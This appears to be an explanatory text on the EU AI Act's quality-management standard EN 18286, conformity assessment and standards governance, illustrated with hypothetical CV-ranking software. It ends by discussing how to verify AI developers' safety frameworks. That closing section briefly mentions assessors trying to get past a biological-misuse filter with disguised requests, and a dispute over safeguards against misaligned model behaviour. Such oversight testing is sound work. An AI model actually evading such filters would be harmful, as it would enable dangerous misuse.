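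The most serious objection is that an organisation can get a certificate for pursuing modest objectives. Buyers can partly make up for this through their contracts, because the AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which can include contractual ones. If an employer's contract requires the software to find 90% of qualified applicants, including those who send scans, the provider has to take that figure into account in its management system, and auditors can ask for the results. The employer should still ask to see the test data, because a certification audit may never sample that contract.

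## EN 18286: the European quality management standard for AI providers

A firm can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while pursuing lower targets than the AI Act would accept. The EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text of the Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The joint committee CEN/CLC JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard to support Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it in the EU's Official Journal took effect on 14 October.

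The fullest public text is the draft that the committee circulated for comment in October 2025. The details below follow that draft and use the clause numbers in the edition from SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body. The final version differs in places. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from the certifier BSI, refers to clauses 8.9 and 9.7, which are not in the draft. The scope also narrowed. The draft addressed every provider of AI systems, but the catalogue entry from EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, describes the final standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems.

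### Quality as compliance

Under ISO 9001, the quality of a product depends partly on what customers expect of it. CEN/CLC JTC 21 defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, ranking software that places women with career breaks too low is of poor quality, even if employers are satisfied with it and find it fast, cheap and pleasant to use, because those traits do not count as quality. According to adamleonsmith, the definition surprises many people who are unfamiliar with quality management systems written for regulation.

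The committee also narrowed the definition of "requirement". In ISO's general vocabulary, a requirement can be an expectation that is "generally implied". The draft removes those words and covers only what is stated and obligatory. Most buyers would assume that a CV-screening system gives the same CV the same score a few hours later. Under the draft, this expectation counts as a requirement only because Article 15 requires consistent performance, and only after the provider has defined "consistent" in writing for its product.

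Because EN 18286 defines quality as compliance, it also includes the Act's requirement for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which then has to be expressed as a number.

### From a legal phrase to a test

The provider starts with a compliance strategy (clause 4.4), which sets out how it will meet the Act's requirements. For each essential requirement, it chooses one or more of these routes:

- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal
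- common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself
- other standards
- other technical solutions, including the provider's own

A provider that uses either of the last two must record which essential requirements the official documents do not fully cover, then justify its own measures and give objective evidence that they meet each requirement. The European standard on accuracy and robustness is unfinished, so a provider preparing now has to do this for Article 15. In the draft's example, a company that makes fall detectors develops its own method from a thorough risk assessment. The provider of the ranking software could similarly adopt the robustness tests in the ISO/IEC 24029 series and explain why they suit CVs.

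The provider then works from the law towards a test:

1. **Requirements (8.3).** It translates the law into explicit features of the product. These have to be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to check. "The software treats unusual CVs fairly" would fail this test. "The software puts at least 90% of qualified applicants in the top group, whatever the layout of their CVs" would pass.
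2. **Specifications (8.3).** It states what the parts of the system must do to meet the requirements. For example, the text-extraction program might have to keep 99% of the words on a two-column page, in the right order.
3. **Verification (8.4).** It tests the system against the specifications, using a documented method and a limit for accepting the result. The conditions must be clear enough for someone else to repeat the test. For software built on a language model, they should include the model version, the temperature and the number of runs per CV.
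4. **Validation (8.4).** It checks that the system suits its intended purpose. This has to happen before release, and also before changes too small to count as substantial modifications. A provider that ships an update every month therefore has to validate it every month.

A recruitment example in the draft's validation clause calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" to find out which possible impacts to investigate. A works council might point out that carers' CVs often have long gaps. However, the clause itself only recommends that providers consider such consultation, so a provider can skip it and still follow the standard.

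### Who sets the acceptance limits

The draft requires "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting test results but does not specify any values. One provider can choose 90% and another 70%, as with objectives under ISO/IEC 42001.

This is surprising given the rules for harmonised standards. As adamleonsmith explains, such a standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as selecting controls from a list, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows. EN 18286 complies with this rule for procedures, since every provider has to write requirements, run tests and set limits. But the provider is still mostly free to choose the numerical limits, and that choice matters at least as much to applicants.

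The draft doesn't set a minimum sample size either, and without one, software that falls short of the limit can pass a small test by luck. Suppose the limit is 90% and the software really finds only 80% of qualified applicants. It would pass 21% of tests with 20 qualified applicants, but less than 0.1% of tests with 200.

The standard goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001 by requiring the provider to justify its limit as a translation of a legal requirement. The provider's technical documentation must be detailed enough to demonstrate compliance to auditors, notified bodies and authorities. A good justification might compare the software with recruiters. If experienced recruiters who read all 400 files find 17 of the 20 qualified applicants, a limit of 18 is much easier to justify than a limit of 14. The provider could also cite the results of competing products or the views of people the software affects.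 An annex to the draft, which contains no requirements, suggests consulting these people on the criteria for acceptable risk. The fact that the provider's first version reached 70% does not, on its own, justify a limit of 70%.

The provider also has to keep its justification for the limit up to date. Top management must make someone responsible for following the technical state of the art, and the provider has to review its quality objectives regularly. If competing products improve from 85% to 95%, a limit of 90% needs a new justification.

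All this has an effect only if someone able to judge the justification reads it. Providers of recruitment software assess their own conformity, so the first outsider to examine the 90% may be an official investigating a complaint years after release. The unfinished standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, could reduce the problem if it names metrics or at least sets criteria for choosing them. Otherwise, a provider that follows EN 18286 can show only that it chose a limit, gave its reasons and tested the system against that limit.

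### Bought-in models and other supplies

Much of the ranking software's behaviour may depend on a general-purpose language model from another company. Under clause 9.2, the provider must check that the components, data and services it buys meet its requirements. It must also set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and keep records. The criteria include a supplier's history of reliability and the likely effect of its product on the AI system. The provider remains responsible for the results of any work it outsources.

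The draft requires the provider to define controls both on the supplier and on what it supplies. It also recommends that the provider tell suppliers about requirements for their quality management, their staff and any checks it wants to carry out on their premises. This may work with a small firm that labels CVs, but a provider with eight employees can hardly inspect the premises of a large AI company and would probably have to accept that company's standard contract.

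The provider then has to rely mostly on controls on the model. It can test each model version on its own CVs before using it, reject versions that fail, and keep a second supplier's model ready. The provider may well learn more from these tests than from a supplier audit, because the supplier's own tests are unlikely to include two-column CVs or career breaks.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. The Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them. Neither requirement gives the provider access to the training process.

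### Knowing which version ran

When a rejected applicant complains, an investigator has to establish which version of the software scored her. Clause 9.1 requires the provider to identify each version, link it to its instructions, documentation and test evidence, and be able to trace it to every business that received it. If the provider discovers that version 4.2 skips the second column of a CV, it can then notify the employers who used that version.

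The draft is weaker on tracing what a product is built from. It only recommends linking each product version to the datasets and to the versions of its components, such as the AI model. A provider that ignores this recommendation might know that version 4.2 scored the applicant on 3 March but not which language model was running that day. It could then not repeat the run or distinguish a fault in its own software from a change in the model. This link should be compulsory for products with a bought-in model.

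### Changes after release

The provider has to review every change to the system, including unintended ones (clause 9.3). If a change is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the AI Act's definition, which the draft adopts, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to a recital to the Act, this is equivalent in substance to the "significant change" that brings older products under the new requirements.

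| Change to the ranking software | Planned in the initial assessment? | Effect | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining every three months, with results inside written limits | Yes | Requirements still met | Not substantial |
| A new text-extraction program that reads two-column CVs correctly | No | Requirements still met | Not substantial |
| Extension from office jobs to nursing | No | New intended purpose | Substantial |
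| A new language model that lowers the scores of people with career breaks | No | Compliance in doubt | Substantial |

The second row is uncertain because the definition does not make clear whether an improvement also "affects" compliance. Read literally, it might, and a provider would then need a new assessment for repairing a fault. It seems more sensible to limit "affects" to changes that put compliance in doubt.

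Small changes can also add up. Suppose the provider allows the share of qualified applicants the system finds to fall by at most one percentage point with each update. Six updates could then lower it from 90% to 84% without any of them failing. The draft requires recurring reviews of whether the risks remain acceptable, which should eventually reveal the decline. The provider would notice it sooner by comparing each version with both the previous one and the one it originally assessed.

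The provider can prepare for changes it expects, which are called pre-determined changes in Clause 9.3.4. The clause is particularly relevant to systems that keep learning. The provider describes in the technical documentation what will change, how performance should change, and how to tell the versions apart. It adds a step-by-step procedure with data, test methods and acceptance limits, and an assessment of new risks and of the combined effect of all the planned changes.

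For the ranking software, a plan might call for retraining every three months on applications from the past year. A new version could be released only if it met the thresholds from the Article 9 risk analysis, both overall and for applicants with career breaks. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. Extending the software to nursing would be outside the plan.

The danger is that plans will be too broad. If "the provider may retrain the model when necessary" were enough, hardly any retraining would count as substantial. The draft discourages such plans by listing expected performance and test limits among a plan's contents, but it only states that the documentation "can" include them. And when a provider assesses its own product, no outsider has to approve the plan.

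### When the supplier updates its model

Model suppliers release new versions on their own schedules. If a supplier offers fixed versions, the provider can keep using the old version while testing the new one, until the supplier withdraws the old one. If the supplier changes the model without changing its name, the ranking software may behave differently from one day to the next even though the provider has changed nothing. The draft treats unintended changes like planned ones, so the provider needs a way to notice them.

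One method is to run 200 stored CVs through the live system every night. Suppose random variation usually moves about 4 of them into or out of the top group. If 30 move one night, the supplier has probably changed something. The provider might then proceed as follows:

1. It returns to the previous model version or, if that is impossible, passes applications to recruiters without a ranking.
2. It runs its full set of tests on the new model, including those for scans, layouts and career breaks.
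3. It checks for risks that nobody had assessed, since a model can find more qualified people overall and still treat one group worse.
4. If all the results are acceptable, it validates the new version, updates the documentation and warns employers that the software may now misjudge different CVs.
5. If the change puts compliance in doubt, it repairs the problem, stays with another model or carries out a new conformity assessment.

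A provider may not be able to plan for a supplier's updates as pre-determined changes. It can write the test procedure and the limits in advance, but it can't say much about how performance will change because it does not know what the supplier will release. A minor update of the same model might fit such a plan, but replacing the model with a new generation probably would not. The provider should ask for fixed versions and enough notice of their withdrawal, since a month may be too short to test a new model and have recruiters check the results.

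### The FDA's approach to AI medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same problem for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission again to make a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

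A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The European draft lists almost the same contents. For example, a manufacturer of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, provided it detects at least as many cases as before. The manufacturer may not release a version under the plan if it fails this test. The FDA expects plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and to leave the device's intended use unchanged.

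The main difference is that FDA staff review the manufacturer's plan, including its acceptance criteria, before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of the ranking software approves its own plan and limits. The American procedure gives much better protection against limits chosen to suit the company, although reviewers can also misjudge a plan. It is costly and needs officials who understand both the technology and its use. EU authorities, which have been slow to establish themselves, could hardly review every recruitment product this way. Reviewing a sample of plans would be more realistic.

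The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, makes ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices, part of US law. Device manufacturers must therefore follow that standard, whereas EN 18286 is one voluntary way to comply with Article 17. The FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspections. Its inspectors may now also ask for internal audit reports, supplier audits and management reviews, which they largely could not do under the previous rule.

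A company that sells AI medical devices in Europe can build the draft standard's requirements into the processes it already has under ISO 13485, as the draft's introduction recommends, instead of running a second quality system. Naderi and colleagues see ISO 13485 as the closest model for the draft's clauses on development, testing and monitoring, which cover the product's life cycle rather than the organisation.

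### Monitoring, incidents and corrective action

**Post-market monitoring** lasts from release until nobody uses the system any more (clause 9.4). The provider must continuously evaluate whether the system still complies, using measurements and feedback, including feedback from people the system affects. The provider again sets its own tolerances and defines in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. A breach may be a single event, a series of events or a gradual shift.

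The provider of the ranking software will find it hard to monitor the system alone because the applications and hiring decisions belong to the employers. In such cases, the draft requires the provider to include monitoring tasks in the instructions for use if they are necessary to reduce risk. The instructions could ask recruiters to carry out the random check of low-ranked files in each round and report the result. The AI Act obliges deployers to monitor the system in line with the instructions. Few employers will welcome the extra reading, so the provider should make reporting easy and check which employers do it.

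**Serious incidents** have short deadlines (9.5). Once the provider has found that its system caused an incident, or considers this reasonably plausible, it must report to the authorities immediately or at the latest within:

- 2 days if the incident involves critical infrastructure
- 10 days if someone has died
- 15 days in all other cases

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It also needs a procedure for employers to report incidents to it and stop using the software.

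For the ranking software, the most relevant kind of serious incident is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Such a breach may be hard to detect. If 20 applicants in a round are qualified and 2 of them have career breaks, one round is too little data to judge how the software treats people with career breaks. Fifty such rounds would include 100 of these people. If the software finds 90% of qualified applicants in general but only 80 of these 100, chance is an unlikely explanation. The reporting procedure works well for accidents that people notice at once, but detecting discrimination depends on the provider pooling data from many employers and looking for a pattern.

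**Corrective action** works much as it does under ISO/IEC 42001 (9.6). If the provider discovers that the software skips the second column of a CV, it must correct the error, deal with the consequences, find the cause, and check whether other products are affected, such as a job-matching tool that uses the same text-extraction program. It must later check that the correction worked. If nobody had tested two-column CVs, it must also change its test procedure.

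The provider also has to tell the relevant parties about a nonconformity and how it has responded (7.3). The draft lists authorities, notified bodies, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and deployers, but not applicants. An employer who learns of the fault could go back and read the two-column CVs from earlier rounds, but this clause does not require anyone to inform the people who lost an interview because of the fault.

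### Compared with ISO/IEC 42001

| | EN 18286 (2025 draft) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers | Responsible development, supply and use of AI, with objectives that the organisation sets |
| Unit of control | Each AI system in a defined set, under a shared QMS | The organisation, or the part of it in scope |
| Risk | Harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | Uncertain effects on the organisation's AI objectives, with a separate assessment of impacts on people and society |
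| Measures | The provider follows all the clauses that apply | The organisation may leave out controls if it can justify this |

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ in their unit of control. If a provider sells three products, an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 could examine test records for one of them as a sample of how the firm works. Under EN 18286, each product needs its own requirements, tests, documentation and monitoring, and good records for two products do not make up for missing records for the third. An auditor may still check only a sample of these records.

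ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover risks to the organisation and to other people, but they treat harm to people differently. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals, but the organisation decides how much weight to give them beside its other objectives. In the draft of EN 18286, harm to people is part of the definition of risk. The draft also includes risks to the provider's own quality management, such as the departure of the only engineer who understands the tests, but keeps them separate from the risks of the AI system.

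A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of that work for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, staff skills, documents and internal reviews. The firm would have to add a legal compliance strategy, requirements and tests for each system, technical documentation, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. BSI sells certification services and training, so it benefits if firms want both standards, but the contents of the two texts support its comparison.

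The same slides examine whether a provider whose systems are not high-risk could use EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 47% of the clauses would work as they stand, 37% would work with reinterpretation, and 16% would lose their meaning. The problem is that the standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so a buyer learns very little from a certificate if few legal requirements apply to the product.

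### What following the standard covers

According to Annex ZA of the draft, EN 18286 covers Article 17(1) of the AI Act, Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the duty in the first sentence of Article 11(1) to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The annex excludes Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt their QMS to their size. This list supports a more modest view of the standard than CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which says that it "changes everything". The annex in the final version may differ, so a provider should check it before relying on the standard, particularly for Article 72.

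Two remarks in the draft annex further limit what the standard covers. It covers the risk management part of Article 17 only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9, and following EN 18286 cannot establish that compliance. The opening words of Article 17 require a QMS that ensures compliance with the whole Act, but the standard covers them only "to the extent the obligations are covered by Article 17". A provider therefore cannot use its QMS's conformity with EN 18286 as proof that its software is accurate enough.

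Article 15 is missing from the list. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the standard as a complement to others on subjects such as risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Until the standard on accuracy and robustness is ready, the provider of the ranking software can use EN 18286 to show that it has a suitable procedure for testing two-column CVs, but it needs the test results to show that the software reads them correctly.

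## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Before the provider may sell the ranking software in the EU, it has to collect its test results and other evidence in a file, check the software against the Act's requirements (the conformity assessment) and sign a declaration that the software meets them. Providers of recruitment software carry out the assessment themselves, while some other providers need an outside body to do it.

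### From evidence to market

1. **Technical documentation.** The provider describes the system and the evidence for it in a file.
2. **Conformity assessment.** The provider or a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task, compares the evidence with the requirements.
3. **EU declaration of conformity.** The provider states, on its sole responsibility, that the system complies, and lists the standards it relied on.
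4. **CE marking.** Software sold online can carry the marking in digital form, for example on a screen that users can easily reach. If a notified body took part, its number follows the marking, so an employer who sees no number can tell that the provider assessed itself.
5. **Registration.** The provider enters the system in an EU database, with its intended purpose and the countries where it is on sale. Most entries are open to the public.
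6. **Market surveillance.** After release, national authorities can demand the file and the training and test data. They can see the source code too, but only if they need it and other checks have not been enough. They can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and fines for most breaches run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The CE marking is therefore the provider's own statement. No authority approves the ranking software before employers start using it.

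### The file for the ranking software

Annex IV of the Act sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For the ranking software, the file would include:

| Part of the file | What the provider records |
|---|---|
| General description | The intended purpose (ranking applicants for office jobs), the version, the hardware and other software it needs, and the instructions for use |
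| Development | The bought-in language model, how the provider adapted it, what the score is meant to measure, and which trade-offs the provider accepted |
| Data | Where the training CVs came from, who labelled them and how staff cleaned them |
| Tests | Metrics, test data and results, including those on possible discrimination, in reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed |
| Performance and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, such as applicants with career breaks, and the errors the provider foresees |
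| Choice of metrics | Why the share of qualified applicants found suits hiring better than plain accuracy |
| Risks and oversight | The Article 9 analysis, the protection against hidden keywords, and how a recruiter can overrule a score |
| Changes | What the provider has altered since the first release, and the changes it planned in advance |
| Standards | EN 18286 for quality management, and the provider's own solutions where it has no harmonised standard to follow |
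| After release | The plan for post-market monitoring |
| Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |

The provider must keep this file and its QMS records for ten years after it puts the software on the market. It must keep any software-generated logs it controls for at least six months. Small firms may use a simplified documentation form. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 amendments simplify documentation duties for SMEs and small mid-cap enterprises.

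### Internal control

Once the file is complete, the provider makes three checks under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its QMS complies with Article 17. It examines the file to see whether the software meets the product requirements, including those in Article 15. It also verifies that it designed the software, and will monitor it, as the file describes.

Suppose the second check reveals the failed layout test, in which the software found only 150 of 200 qualified applicants with two-column CVs, below the required minimum of 176. The provider can't honestly sign the declaration. It replaces the text-extraction program and repeats the test. The software now finds 179, and the provider adds the new report to the file. During the third check, a manager notices that the file lists in-house recruiters as the labellers of the training data, although an outside firm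 labelled half of it. The provider corrects the entry and checks whether the firm's labels differ from the recruiters'.

All three checks in Annex VI can be done from documents alone. The annex does not require the software to be run again, so the assessment can be no more reliable than the test reports in the file. It also does not require the person who checks the file to be independent of the team that built the software. A careful provider could still have someone outside that team do the assessment and test the software on CVs the developers have never seen.

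### When a notified body takes part

| Route | Systems | Who assesses the file | Outside tests of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam scoring and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider | None required |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Biometric systems, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The notified body | Yes, if the provider's own tests do not satisfy the notified body |
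| Product legislation | AI in products such as medical devices | Usually the notified body for that product | Yes, on the same condition |

Biometric systems include software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the QMS and the technical documentation. It can access the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. The certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and the notified body carries out periodic audits during that time.

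These powers are much broader than those of an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, who is not required to test the AI system. But the notified body also starts from documents and may never test the system if it finds the provider's reports convincing.

For AI in medical devices, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the EU's medical device law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Software that detects bleeding in brain scans, for example, would normally need a notified body under the medical device law. That body examines the clinical evidence and the AI evidence together, and its powers over data, tests and models under Annex VII of the AI Act still apply. It needs enough AI expertise to use those powers, which a body that has mainly assessed hip implants may lack.

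Notified bodies are likely to be scarce at first. Each member state must set up an authority to assess candidates before it can designate any, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that these national arrangements are late. The EU previously ran short of notified bodies with the capacity to assess medical devices after it tightened its rules for them, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the transition for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

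The delay in the standards adds to the demand for outside assessment. A provider of biometric software may use internal control only if it can apply harmonised standards or common specifications to the product requirements, and none are currently available. If there are still none when the requirements take effect, every such provider will need an outside assessment. The provider of the ranking software also lacks standards to apply, but it may still assess itself.

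### Presumption of conformity and how an authority can rebut it

A provider normally has to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. If it has followed a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, it benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which then has to disprove conformity. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Small firms probably benefit most, since they have the fewest resources to develop and defend their own methods.

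EN 18286 is the first standard to have this effect under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert (2026) identifies the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The European Commission evidently accepts that a QMS standard can create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A strict reader could doubt this, because the Commission's request to the standards bodies described the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17. It rejected that standard because of its aims and its concept of risk, not because the presumption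 could not cover Article 17.

An authority can rebut the presumption or show that it does not apply:

- The provider did not follow the standard. Perhaps staff skipped the layout tests that their own procedure required.
- The standard does not cover the requirement in question.
- The system fails the requirement even though the provider followed the standard.

If the standard itself is flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can raise a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An authority can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

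Suppose an official tests the ranking software on 200 qualified applicants with two-column CVs. The software finds 150 of them, or 75%, although the provider declared 90% for any layout. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the provider has no presumption of accuracy because EN 18286 does not cover Article 15. The presumption about its quality management system might still hold. If staff followed every procedure but missed page layout in their risk analysis, the official would have to show that the analysis itself fell short of the standard.

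The presumption does not settle private disputes either. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about crushed rock that damaged a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a presumption did not bind a national court deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, an employer could probably still sue over ranking software that was unfit for its purpose.

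### The standards still missing

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Only the quality management standard is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. The trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229, now comes in parts, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers only logging, the automatic recording of what a system does.

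| Subject | Document | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, at enquiry since May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Other work in the prEN 18229 series | Unfinished |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, at enquiry since May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Unfinished |

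After the enquiry, the national members vote on the final text, and the Commission reviews it before citing it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the standards on risk management and cybersecurity would be cited around May 2027, some seven months before the requirements apply to recruitment software. A standard on accuracy or robustness that began its enquiry after early December 2026 would not be cited before those requirements apply.

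For now, an authority must presume that a provider following EN 18286 has a sound QMS, but no harmonised standard specifies how accurate or robust the provider's software must be. An employer who sees "EN 18286" on a declaration of conformity could easily think it refers to the software's performance. Providers could prevent this by naming the articles that each standard on the declaration covers.

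It is odd that the management standard came first, because the checklist the Commission uses to review harmonised standards calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. A QMS standard can hardly avoid covering competence and resources, because Article 17 regulates the company. The checklist also calls for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively, which the ranking software needs most for Article 15.

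### Common specifications as a substitute

When standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so in practice they are more binding than a standard.

In February 2026, the European Commission had no plans to use this power. It wanted to keep the technical knowledge and consensus that standards committees provide, and suggested that guidance could fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it creates no presumption of conformity and would not allow providers of biometric systems to use internal control.

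Common specifications could be worthwhile, especially for accuracy and robustness. A short specification for recruitment software could require test results for scanned CVs, different CV layouts and career breaks, without waiting for agreement on every kind of high-risk AI. However, the Commission would have to choose the metrics itself, with less help from the people who build such systems.

### The argument over self-assessment

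The Act's recitals justify internal control on the grounds that professional certifiers have limited experience with these systems, and present it as the general rule "at least in an initial phase". Many other products with a CE marking, such as most household electronics, also reach the market without a notified body. The provider knows its software better than any outside assessor, can assess a new version without waiting for one, and risks a fine if it signs a false declaration. Compulsory outside assessment would also achieve little if no competent assessors were available.

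These are good reasons for a cautious start, but the comparison with electronics is weak. Surveillance after release depends heavily on complaints. The owner of a toaster that catches fire will notice and complain, but few rejected applicants will, because they seldom know of an error. The provider also assesses itself against thresholds it sets.

Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to recruitment and the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A cheaper reform would keep self-assessment of documents but have an independent laboratory test the software on CVs that the provider has never seen. This would address the main weakness of Annex VI without a full audit of the provider.

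### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards have legal effects, but private organisations write them, largely out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the joint committee CEN/CLC JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and that a few large companies dominated its work. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites a code of conduct that makes transparency a principle of the process. Under the same code, participants must not reveal the identity or affiliation of others when they pass on what they heard outside the official minutes.

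CEO took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes, its working documents and the affiliations of its experts, and consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission replied in February 2026 with several arguments:

- Standards bodies are private organisations, and the Commission does not know for whom the experts work. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each of them.
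- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.
- Drafts become part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites them, and disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.
- The Commission monitors the work through seven registered observers and reviews the results.

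On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against CEO's accusation, because the figure combines four different groups and an "independent" may be a consultant with undisclosed clients. Headcount is also a poor measure of who has the time to draft. Still, large companies do not hold every important post. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and a trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness.

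In their reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that any interested party can comment during the public enquiry. They also listed a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as efforts that go beyond usual practice. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), states that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

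The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. In her letter to the Commission, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that in 2024 the Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

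The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions, which are not binding. She announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

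Standards bodies sell their texts, even as drafts, so the commercial argument for not making them public is plausible. The argument is much weaker for the experts' affiliations, because these are not sold. If a committee decides how many qualified applicants recruitment software may miss, applicants have good reason to ask how many committee members work for companies that make such software.

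## Showing that developers follow their own safety protocols

The language model inside the ranking software may come from one of the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these companies have published a safety framework, which sets out the tests they will run on a model and what they will do if it reaches a given level of risk. Frameworks mainly cover catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical knowledge to make biological weapons. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards that its framework prescribed.

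The developer chooses the risk levels in its framework, much as a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own objectives. Showing that the developer followed its framework therefore does not by itself prove that the model is safe.

### Checking a promise against the records

Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test every model for its ability to help a novice plan a biological attack. If the model scores above 50%, the developer will release it only with a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. To check this promise for one release, an assessor needs:

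1. a test report that predates the release and concerns the same version of the model
2. the score, and a record of who decided to go ahead
3. evidence that the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, including those that users have disguised
4. evidence that the filter was running for every user after the release

The assessor can check the first two items by reading documents, but should try to get past the filter before accepting the third. The fourth requires access to the live system or its logs.

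A vague promise, such as one to use "appropriate safeguards", is much harder to check than a specific one. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Because they read the requirement differently, the two sides could have agreed on every fact about the release and still disagreed on whether OpenAI had met it.

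### The EU Code of Practice

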